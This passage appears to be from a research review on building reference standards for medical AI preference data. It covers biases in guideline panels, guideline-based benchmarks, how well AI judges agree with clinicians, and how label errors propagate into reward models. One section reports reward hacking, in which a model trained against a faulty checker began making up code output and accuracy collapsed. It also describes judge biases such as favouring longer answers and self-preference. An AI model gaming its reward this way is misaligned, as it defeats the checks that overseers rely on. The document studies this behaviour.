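The pattern could also arise without bias. GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in certain situations, including when the benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic. For example, the European Society of Cardiology strongly advised against combining oral anticoagulants with antiplatelet drugs in patients with chronic arterial disease, because low-quality evidence pointed to a high risk of serious bleeding. If votes against treatments often involve dangers like this, the certainty of the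 evidence should influence those votes less. The survey can't distinguish this explanation from "yes" bias.

*Guideline panel social dynamics influence the development of clinical practice recommendations* (2024), a review of 12 studies from six countries, also describes a "yes" bias in panel meetings. Djulbegovic and colleagues advise panels to word nearly every vote as a vote for something. That would make the votes comparable, but if people agree too readily, they would do so with every proposal.

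### What discussion does

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty of evidence and intervention's benefits and harms are key determinants*, surveyed 153 voting members of 12 panels, which may include some of the same haematology panels. Members often changed their judgements as a result of their panel's meeting, at rates ranging from 67% for certainty of evidence to 92% for the balance of benefits and harms.

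These changes could be a good sign, since panels meet partly so that members can reconsider their views, but they don't show that judgements improved. A few people also did much of the talking. In a study that mapped the conversation at one two-day meeting of 20 members, the chair, co-chair and methodologist (the expert on research methods) started 53% of all communications and received 60%. About 42% of these three people's communications were with one another. After breaks, members tended to resume discussion with the same people as before.

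Chairs have to run meetings and methodologists have to explain the evidence, so some of this imbalance is normal. It becomes a problem when their opinions carry extra weight. The review of 12 studies found imbalances in other meetings too. Patient representatives contributed least, and men and physicians spoke more in groups that mixed professions.

Seniority is not a good reason to give someone's opinion extra weight. In the haematology panels, older members tended to make stronger recommendations and more experienced members weaker ones. Age and experience were closely correlated (0.85), so the researchers considered these opposite effects spurious.

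### Strong advice on weak evidence

The 12-panel study also estimated how likely members were to make a strong recommendation for a treatment when they thought its benefits outweighed its harms. The probability was 85% when the certainty of the evidence was high, 74% when it was moderate, 50% when it was low and 22% when it was very low. GRADE, however, reserves strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence for special circumstances.

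In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined whether panels make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence more often when they rely openly on expert consensus. They analysed 2,528 recommendations from American heart and cancer organisations, which label each one as consensus-based or evidence-based. Two reviewers judged whether each strong recommendation on low-quality evidence met one of the five exceptions that GRADE accepts.

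| Guidelines and method | Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Strong | Strong without an accepted exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, consensus | 200 | 58% | 56% |
| Heart, evidence-based | 304 | 38% | 31% |
| Cancer, consensus | 292 | 32% | 25% |
| Cancer, evidence-based | 112 | 27% | 9% |

Yao and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual guidelines and found that consensus-based recommendations had higher odds of being strong without justification than evidence-based ones. The odds were 2.6 times as high in the heart guidelines and 5.1 times as high in the cancer guidelines. The cancer figure is very uncertain (interval 1.6 to 16) because only 10 evidence-based cancer recommendations were strong without justification.

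The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the consensus method. Panels use consensus mainly when evidence is scarce, so the two methods rarely answer the same kind of question. Some of the "unjustified" advice is also sensible. Yao and colleagues cite, for example, a recommendation to calculate a patient's individual risks before heart-valve surgery and discuss them with the patient. That advice doesn't need a trial to support it, but they didn't separate such statements from the rest.

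Even so, the evidence-based label provides limited protection against unjustified strong recommendations. Evidence-based heart guidelines made them in 31% of cases where the evidence was poor. Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found rates of 24% at WHO, 13% at the Endocrine Society and 3.3% at UpToDate, an online reference for clinicians. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* analysed a set of national guidelines and found that 78 of 151 strong recommendations rested on very low-certainty evidence or no studies.

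In interviews for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), WHO panel members said they made strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence because of political considerations, doubts that conditional recommendations were useful, and concern that people would ignore them. Some were also certain of the benefits despite their own rating of the evidence. The strength of a recommendation can therefore partly reflect how the panel wants readers to behave.

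### Lessons for preference labels

Guideline panels spend days on treatments for whole groups of patients, whereas a labeller may spend a minute comparing two texts. None of these studies involved labelling AI answers, so applying their findings to preference labels is an inference. Several precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort.

A labelling form should ask which answer is better and then, separately, how much better. If clinicians agree less on strength than on direction, as the transfusion panel appeared to, one clinician's "much better" is a poor basis for giving a pair extra weight in training. A developer could still use that clinician's choice of the better answer and wait for more ratings before using the strength.

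Clinicians should also vote on each pair both before and after discussing it, and the developer should keep both votes. The final vote alone doesn't show how the group reached agreement. If a lone dissenter won the others over by pointing out a drug interaction, the second vote is an improvement, but it may not be if the dissenter was the head of department and gave no reason.

The wording of the question should not favour either answer. "Which answer is better?" is more neutral than "Do you agree that answer B is better?", especially if the form shows the answers in random order. The risk of "yes" bias is probably greatest when clinicians check labels or rubrics that a model has already written, because anchoring also pulls them towards the draft. The developer can have clinicians judge a sample of the same pairs without seeing the AI label, then compare how often they agree with the label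 when it is shown and when it is hidden. Planting deliberately wrong labels would also show how often clinicians approve mistakes.

Finally, clinicians should record how certain the evidence is separately from how strongly they prefer an answer. The European advice on anticoagulants shows why one scale can't represent both. A clinician might strongly prefer an answer that warns about a possible fatal bleed while knowing that the studies behind the warning are weak. An AI judge that disagrees with a label based on good evidence is probably wrong, but disagreement reveals much less about the judge when the evidence is poor and the clinicians' preference is weak.

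### Guidelines in place of expert opinion

If expert judgement varies this much, developers might do better to test answers against published guidelines. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, a critique of HealthBench. They argue that the benchmark's reliance on expert opinion could build regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into medical models, with the worst effects in low- and middle-income countries.

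One proposal is to tie the rewards used in training to systematic reviews, GRADE ratings and guidelines with recorded versions. Each rubric criterion would link to a guideline, and the score would reflect the strength of the evidence. The proposal also includes rules for overriding a guideline in particular contexts, and later feedback from patients' outcomes.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links its scoring criteria to published sources. It draws on about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. Each criterion that contains a medical claim has a record of the source's title, year, version and exact wording, along with details such as the patients it covers, the region and the certainty of the evidence. Someone who disputes a score can look up the passage behind it, which they couldn't do if the criterion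 rested only on a physician having written it.

Guidelines can also supply far more test material than clinicians could write. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) started with 354 US topic summaries from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Their software used Google's Gemini models to extract recommendations, turn treatment advice into decision trees and write a patient case for each branch. This produced 32,621 cases that passed automated checks. *GAPS* (2025) automatically generates rubrics from guidelines, so that each item is supported by evidence.

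The change from expert opinion to guidelines may be smaller than it sounds. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) analysed HealthBench Professional, a related test of conversations started by medical professionals, and found that about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts or decisions were already grounded in a passage from a guideline or similar document. For such criteria, developers may be paying clinicians largely to restate published advice, which a model could extract and clinicians could then check.

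The weight given to each criterion would have to reflect the severity of the possible harm as well as the quality of the studies. If criteria with weak evidence counted for little, an answer could omit the warning about anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs and lose hardly any marks, although the omission might kill someone.

### Where guidelines fall short

Guidelines still contain much expert opinion. Of the recommendations Yao and colleagues analysed, 36% rested on evidence that the organisations themselves rated as low-quality. *BMJ Best Practice* provides expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal. A developer who adopts such a source replaces the opinions of hired clinicians with those of a guideline panel, which has usually studied the question for longer but has the weaknesses described above.

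Some questions have little guidance to adopt. Mutisya and colleagues point to sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to guidelines that don't match the region where people use a model. Guidelines are also little help when both answers follow the recommended treatment but one is clearer or kinder.

Patients with several conditions pose a harder problem. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who often missed her medicines. Her swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, and the furosemide she took to treat it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped diltiazem, reduced furosemide and simplified her other prescriptions. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites guidelines, suggested more furosemide and additional drugs. This is one case, chosen to make a point, and a better model might have applied the same guidelines more sensibly.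 But a reference standard that rewarded only the guideline's usual steps could have marked the physician's successful plan as the worse answer.

Doctors often depart from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which care followed them only about 55% to 60% of the time. When Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 cases, an AI grader judged that 50.5% of the plans followed the guidance. Most of the shortfall came from omissions, such as missing tests or safety checks, and only 2% of plans had a major fault. Some omissions were probably real mistakes, particularly in specialist cases, but doctors also write brief notes and spread tests over several visits. A guideline-based reference will tend to favour the more exhaustive answer, even when a good doctor would do less.

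### Ageing and national differences

Estimates of how quickly guidelines go out of date depend on whether researchers count whole guidelines or individual recommendations. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites an estimate by Shekelle and colleagues, based on 17 guidelines, that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. According to *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*, about 20% of individual recommendations are out of date within three years. Revisions can take longer than either period. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions of nine guidelines from NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service.

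Recommendations on fast-moving subjects don't last as long. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations that panels kept under continuous review, and found that those about treatments or other interventions lasted a median of 354 days.

*BMJ Best Practice* also changes quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, its editors revised 283 of the 354 US topics in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, who found substantive clinical changes in 140, about 40% of all 354. A single new dose limit could count as a substantive change, so most of the advice in those topics may have stayed the same, but the better answer in a preference pair could depend on that limit.

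Advice also differs between countries. For 82 topics with both a US and an international edition, Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 cases around differences such as diagnostic thresholds and preferred drugs. They chose topics where the editions disagreed, so the cases don't show how often national guidelines conflict in general. Without access to the guidance, the seven Gemini models they tested followed the US edition more often than the international one, by 11.1 percentage points. Sometimes a model used British terms such as "999" while applying American thresholds. An AI judge with the same tendency could prefer the American treatment for a British patient and cite a real guideline in support.

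Giving a model the correct guideline helps, but the model doesn't always follow it. When given the matching regional text, the models followed it in 82.4% of US cases and 77.0% of international ones on average. They did better on the general test when they received a short relevant extract instead of the whole document. Finding the right document can also be difficult. When the best of these models had to choose up to five topics by title, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases that didn't yet have a diagnosis. Patients often ask about symptoms before they have a diagnosis, so their questions may be among the hardest to match with a guideline.

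Kaul and Khurshid would rely less on opinions and guidelines and more on how real patients fared after treatment. That is the right goal for questions about which treatment works, but outcome data can't yet determine which response is better in most preference pairs. Few datasets could show whether a patient did better after reading one paragraph about ibuprofen instead of another.

For now, the most practical reference combines guidelines with clinicians' judgement. If a current local guideline gives clear advice based on good evidence, it should decide the factual part of a label, but a clinician should be able to override it for a particular patient by recording a reason. Clinicians can then spend most of their time on questions that guidelines don't answer and cases where following them might harm the patient. If the developer also records which guideline version each label is based on,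 they can find the pairs affected by a revision, such as a change to the advice on warfarin, and send only those back for review.

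## How closely AI judges match clinicians

Even with a good guideline or rubric, someone has to decide whether each answer meets it. When clinicians are scarce, developers usually use an AI judge. In published comparisons, agreement between AI judges and clinicians ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending largely on what the judge had to decide and whose opinion counted as correct.

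### What a review of 134 studies found

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges for medical tasks. Raw agreement with experts, charted for 13 of these studies, had a median of 83% and a range of 66% to 96%. In 10 studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78 and the range was 0.59 to 0.88. Correlations between judges' and experts' scores, also charted for 13 studies, had a median of 0.69 and a range of 0.40 to 0.94.

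A median kappa of 0.78 is high, and above the 0.61 that Philipp and colleagues found between two physicians who had a reference answer. But these medians describe a minority of the studies, since the three charts cover at most 36 of the 134 (27%). The share that tested their judges is probably higher than 27%, because other studies used measures such as F1. Li and colleagues recorded whether each study had compared its judge with human experts, but they don't report how many had. Researchers may also be more likely to publish good agreement figures, which would raise the medians.

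The weaker results for correlation matter more than they might seem to, because preference labels depend on how a judge orders the answers. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than the experts do never matches their scores, but it correlates perfectly with them and would still pick the right answer in every pair. A correlation across many different questions can still overstate how well a judge ranks answers to the same question, because part of it may come from recognising which questions are easy to answer well.

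One AI judge in the review, from work by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) on summaries of medical text, agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

An AI judge's rate of agreement with experts means little unless the reader knows how the researchers combined the experts' opinions. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. In *ClinAlign*, the physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split on the other 44.8%. A judge that chose at random would match at least one physician on every split pair and on half of the unanimous pairs, or about 72% of all pairs. It would match the majority on 50%.

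Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. A developer who tests a judge only on unaltered examples could easily miss this drop, which matters because faulty answers are the ones a judge most needs to handle well.

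### Where judges do as well as another clinician

Clinicians disagree among themselves, so a fairer test of an AI judge is whether it matches a clinician as closely as a second clinician would, and some judges do.

MedHELM (Bedi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, uses a jury of several models to score open answers. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians' ratings was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians, but both figures are low. BERTScore, a much simpler program that measures how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference text, reached 0.44. BERTScore can't distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one, yet it agreed with clinicians as well as they agreed with each other, so the jury's result is weak evidence of medical judgement.

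The largest favourable study, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), tested Hyperscribe, a system that turns a recorded consultation into updates to the patient's chart. For each of 823 encounters, two clinicians independently picked the best and worst of three to five AI-written notes, and each wrote a rubric to explain the difference. OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric for each case. An AI scorer then applied all three rubrics to ten notes from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

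Shah and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between the two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between the clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and o3's. By then, o3's rubric agreed with a clinician's on about 72% of pairs, about as many as another clinician's rubric did.

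Over the seven versions of the notes, agreement between clinicians fell a long way and agreement with o3 rose a little. Shah and colleagues credit this partly to better AI rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the same rubrics were used for all seven versions, so only the notes changed. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which meant that most notes were good and the order among them was partly noise. One possible reason for the change in agreement is that clinicians had written their rubrics around faults that newer notes no longer had.

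The setup also brings the rankings closer together. The same AI scorer applied every rubric, and every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart. A typical clinician's rubric had only five criteria, including those two. Shah and colleagues also accepted a clinician's rubric only if the scorer consistently rated the clinician's best note above the worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed. Some of the rest may have been early drafts, but the scorer evidently couldn't always reproduce even a clinician's choice between the best and worst notes.

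A clinician took about 18 minutes to write a rubric, at a cost of $29.50, while o3 wrote one for two cents. For a narrow question, such as whether a note records what was said, a developer could still reasonably use AI rubrics for most cases and clinicians' rubrics as a check. Shah and colleagues recommend roughly this. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded their study. The researchers deliberately did not assess whether the clinical decisions were good, which a preference label on medical advice has to capture.

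### Scoring clinical reasoning

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on harder tasks. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a benchmark of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers in seven earlier studies. Clinicians wrote some of the answers and AI models wrote the others. Eight language models then scored the answers using only the published rubric.

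The table gives the results for the three strongest companies' models. For the two diagnosis tasks, a judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on a scale from 0 to 5. For the other tasks, the scores had to be within 10% of the full scale. Weighted kappa is in brackets.

| Task | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
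| Diagnosing published puzzle cases | 92% (0.68) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% (0.92) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) |
| Treatment and management decisions | 95% (0.90) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) |
| Reasoning in written notes | 77% (0.83) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) |
| Diagnosing real emergency patients | 88% (0.66) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) |

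No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. By raw agreement, the best of the three models matched them on three tasks. By kappa, it matched them only on the emergency cases, although it came within 0.03 on three of the other tasks. The comparison also gives the judges an advantage. When several physicians had scored an answer, Buckley and colleagues compared the judge with the physicians' reconciled or average score, which is steadier than the single colleague's score that each physician was compared with.

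Qwen3-32B, the model that marked answers in *ClinAlign*, scored below the physicians' raw agreement on every task, by 1 to 23 points. This makes checking its *ClinAlign* marks against physicians more important than the check against GPT-4.1 that Lyu and colleagues reported. It doesn't show that those marks were wrong, because scoring clinical reasoning is harder than deciding whether an answer meets one criterion.

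Much of the disagreement was about strictness. On the 19-point rubric, physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74% of the available marks, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. If a judge is equally strict with both answers in a pair, its strictness doesn't change which one it prefers, so the 28% and 30% in the table are less alarming for preference data than for a safety test with a pass mark.

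A developer would have to measure and correct each judge's strictness separately for each kind of task. Claude, for example, was the strictest of the three on the puzzle cases, at 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases, at 82% against the physicians' 78%.

Buckley and colleagues also tried a jury, averaging the three models' scores. Agreement was 83% on the puzzle cases and 44% on the 19-point rubric, worse than the best single model on each. Two of the three models were too harsh on the 19-point rubric, which lowered the average. Training a smaller model on physicians' scores did more to improve agreement.

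### Judges that approve too much

A project in Zanzibar shows how a weak AI judge can look like a good one. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives that runs offline on an Android phone. Before using an AI judge to evaluate the assistant, Ren tested five candidate judges on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had marked "met" or "not met".

The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed with one another. "Faults caught" is the share of the physicians' "not met" marks that the judge also gave. The last two columns were calculated from Ren's figures. "Objections upheld" is the share of the judge's "not met" marks that the physicians also gave.

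| Judge | Agreement | Faults caught | Objections upheld | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 44.6% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 55.3% | 58% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 67.9% | 42% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 69.5% | 38% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 81.9% | 32% | 0.32 |

Three of the five AI judges have lower raw agreement with the physicians than a program that approves everything. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest agreement but misses more than half of the faults. GPT-5 has the lowest agreement and catches four in five faults, but the physicians didn't share two-thirds of its objections.

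Which of the real judges is best depends on how a developer weighs false alarms against missed faults. Kappa ranks GPT-5 last, which suits a developer who considers the two errors equally bad. But GPT-5's false alarms may be acceptable if the fault that would otherwise be missed is the omission of a warning about warfarin.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall rate of "met" was closest to the physicians' and because anyone can run it and reproduce the scores. That is sensible for estimating an assistant's average quality. For preference labels, a false alarm does no harm if the judge raises it against both answers, but it can reverse the label if the judge raises it against only one. Ren's figures can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because they treat each answer separately.

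The physicians agreed on every item in the table, so these items were probably easier than average. The judges might do worse on the other items, which have no clear reference.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

The fluent warfarin answer in the opening example is flawed because it omits a warning, though it contains no false statement. AI judges seem particularly poor at detecting missing warnings.

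In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether answers to patients omitted anything important. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. The models rated the answers using a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, or a checklist written for the question. Of the answers, 540 came from MedExpert, in which clinicians had recorded each omission and how much harm it could do, and 1,281 came from HealthBench.

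AI judges told complete answers from incomplete ones with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench (0.5 is chance). Biomedical training didn't help. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinic would have to send 90% to 92% of all answers to a clinician, so the judge would save little work.

Adding examples to the prompt made some results look much better. For Llama with the three-point scale on HealthBench, the F1 score for finding incomplete answers rose from 0.07 to 0.61, mostly because Llama flagged more answers. DeLucia and colleagues say that AUC stayed flat, which is broadly right, although in this case it rose from 0.53 to 0.63. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist on MedExpert flagged nearly every answer. It caught all the incomplete ones, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole set.

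Judges often reached the same verdict as the reference but for a different reason. When both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping ones in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge objected that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

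Both points are reasonable, and a good answer might include both. But a preference label depends on which omission matters more. If one answer left out the falling weights and the other left out pre-eclampsia, the clinician and the judge would probably choose different answers, even though each would call both answers incomplete.

Language models produced part of this evidence. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. DeLucia and colleagues then counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria. The HealthBench results therefore compare the judges partly with another model. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, decided whether the stated reasons matched, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labelled.

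The main conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4.1, because clinicians supplied the MedExpert reference directly and the judges did even worse there. The 24.6% figure is less certain. DeLucia and colleagues say they excluded the HealthBench checklist results, in which judges had the same physician-written criteria as GPT-4.1, but the published counts total 27,135 comparisons, and excluding those results would leave at most 23,472. If they were included, they would tend to raise the share of matching reasons, so the true figure may be lower.

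### Why some results are good and others poor

The checklist results suggest that developers could make omissions easier to find by asking judges about specific items. Judges had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench with the physicians' own criteria, but 0.50 or 0.51 on the MedExpert questions with criteria that a model had written. DeLucia and colleagues point out that the high figures are circular, because they show only that judges agree with GPT-4.1 about the same checklist. Still, "does the answer warn that ibuprofen and warfarin can cause serious bleeding?" is a much easier question than "is anything missing?", because the judge can look for a sentence instead of having to think of the interaction itself.

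AI judges in the review also agreed closely with experts on small, checkable questions. Judges that compared individual statements in hospital summaries with the patient's record agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. The jury in *GAPS*, which marked lung-cancer answers against fixed criteria, reached 90% agreement. Agreement was 73% on mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. In another study of counselling, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores, although the same model had a kappa of 0.88 when it assessed medical image quality.

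Clinicians also agree with one another more on narrow questions, so the judges' better results there come partly from having more consistent clinician ratings to match. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the judge's errors, especially on mental health, where the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed so much.

Judges can also miss errors that are present in the text. Vasilev and colleagues (2025), whose study of health-record summaries is included in the review, found judges unreliable at spotting invented facts. On some qualities, the judges' scores tracked the experts' less closely than BERTScore did. The hospital-summary judges probably did better because they checked one statement at a time against the record, whereas a judge that grades a whole answer has to find the error first.

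Because results vary so much with the question, an average over several criteria can hide poor performance on one of them. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) measured the error on each criterion separately in *AI Consilium*. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored AI-written second opinions on difficult cases from 0 to 3. After they tuned its instructions, its scores differed from a physician's by an average of 0.50 points for the treatment plan, 0.63 for factual accuracy, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion.

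On the final conclusion, this judge did worse than a program that always answered 1.5, which could never be more than 1.5 points from a physician's rating. The judge's reported error may include a penalty for replies without a usable score. The published decimals also suggest that each of these results is based on only six to nine ratings, far too few to measure safety. Bokov and colleagues still used the judge to rank eight models, but advised caution about small differences on the final conclusion. The judge, itself gpt-oss-120b, ranked that model second. They acknowledge that this may reflect self-preference, though Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of it in the three leading models.

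Two other comparisons from 2026, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, are also discouraging. In the study by Shi and colleagues, more than 400 physicians at several centres rated real, anonymised cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges into a jury improved agreement only a little.

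A study from Rwanda in the review found that judges did worse, and cost more to run, when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Developers who have tested a judge in English may therefore need to test it separately in each language patients use.

### Old judges and new models

Most of this evidence is about models that newer ones have replaced. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review, appearing in 34 of the 134 studies. Newer models have also replaced Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

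Recent studies do include newer models, but often to write the answers rather than judge them. Bokov and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score reports written by GPT-5.6-Sol. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using a judge apparently from the gpt-oss family. Three physicians checked that judge on 108 answers without seeing its ratings or knowing which model had written each answer. The 108 answers came from only 12 cases, so they provide less independent evidence than answers from 108 separate cases would.

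Physicians involved in a benchmark don't always check its AI judge. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "physician-validated" set of 1,296 exchanges in which a model helps a doctor with patients and their records. The validation it describes covers whether the scenarios are realistic and clinically plausible. A language model scores the answers, and a developer would want separate evidence that it scores them as a physician would.

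Late-2026 models have more medical knowledge than those in the tables, so they are probably better at noticing when an answer omits a drug interaction, but they won't necessarily agree with physicians more often. In Ren's test, GPT-5 was stricter than the smaller GPT-5 mini and so agreed with the physicians less often. Some of its objections may have been right, since physicians can also overlook faults, but every such case lowers the judge's agreement score.

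A developer who switches to a newer judge therefore can't assume that agreement with clinicians will stay the same or improve. Buckley and colleagues give the same warning about switching tasks and advise checking even the strongest model on the developer's own cases.

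## How errors in AI labels reach the trained model

An AI judge that agrees with clinicians on 90% of pairs can produce a good medical model or a dangerous one, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, of which 1,000 are about drug interactions. Clinicians pick the better answer 90% of the time on every kind of pair. The judge reverses the clinicians' label on 1,000 pairs and matches it on the rest.

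If those 1,000 errors fall at random, the better answer keeps 90% of the labels it should have won and gains 10% of those it should have lost, so it wins $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the better one wins. This gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52, so the reward model underestimates the difference but still ranks the better answer higher. If the 1,000 errors are instead all the drug-interaction pairs, the better answer wins only 10% of those, and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher on them.

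| Where the 1,000 errors fall | Overall agreement | Score gap, drug interactions | Score gap, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clinicians' own labels) | 100% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| At random | 90% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| On every drug-interaction pair | 90% | −2.20 | 2.20 |

The judge with the systematic error gives better labels on the other 9,000 pairs, so a test with few drug questions would favour it.

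If a share $e$ of the labels on some kind of case is wrong, the reward model learns a true preference $p$ as $e + (1 - 2e)p$. The learned preference still favors the same answer as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. For example, a judge that erred on 40% of drug-interaction pairs would reduce a true 90% preference for the safer answer to 58%, which is weak but still in the right direction. The calculation assumes that the reward model can distinguish drug-interaction pairs from the rest. If it can't, the errors spread across everything else it learns and behave more like random errors.

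### Planted errors in arithmetic and code

Researchers have tested this in arithmetic and coding, where they can use a program to determine the right answer and can introduce errors deliberately. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that they had made faulty in different ways. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the models' final performance. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also only delayed training, because the model learned to avoid that format.

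Accepting wrong answers in a predictable way did much more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model stalled at 64.3% accuracy, against 85.6% with a correct checker, although using the word was harmless in itself. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

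The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much the trained model's performance suffered. Performance could collapse when the checker's false acceptances fell unevenly around the true total. A version that accepted near misses evenly on both sides made more errors but only limited performance.

Random errors can also harm training when there are enough of them. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In the coding experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score fell from 0.892 with 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections to 0.869 with 30% of each, though most settings were run only once.

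None of these experiments involved medicine or preference pairs. They support the general point that a pattern the model can learn to exploit is worse than scattered mistakes, but they can't show which patterns medical judges have.

### Length, style and order

AI models that judge medical answers seem to favour longer ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. The same models then ranked all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated consultations, the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

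A preference for longer answers isn't proof of an error, because longer answers may contain more useful advice. A study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence. It paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the answers high scores. But DeLucia and colleagues cite a general-purpose study that found no length bias when GPT-4-Turbo marked answers with a rubric written for each task.

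Clinicians also have preferences about presentation, such as the one for bold text that Wu and colleagues measured. If an AI judge shares such a preference, comparing its labels with clinicians' labels won't reveal the problem, and a model trained on either set will learn the preference.

Bias from answer order is easier to deal with. Judges may favour the first answer in a pair, according to the review by Li and colleagues. If a developer always put a doctor's reply first and a model's second, this bias would become a systematic preference for doctors' replies. Shuffling the order turns it into random error, which training can tolerate. The developer can't shuffle length or fluency in the same way, because they are part of the answer itself.

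### A judge's own family of models

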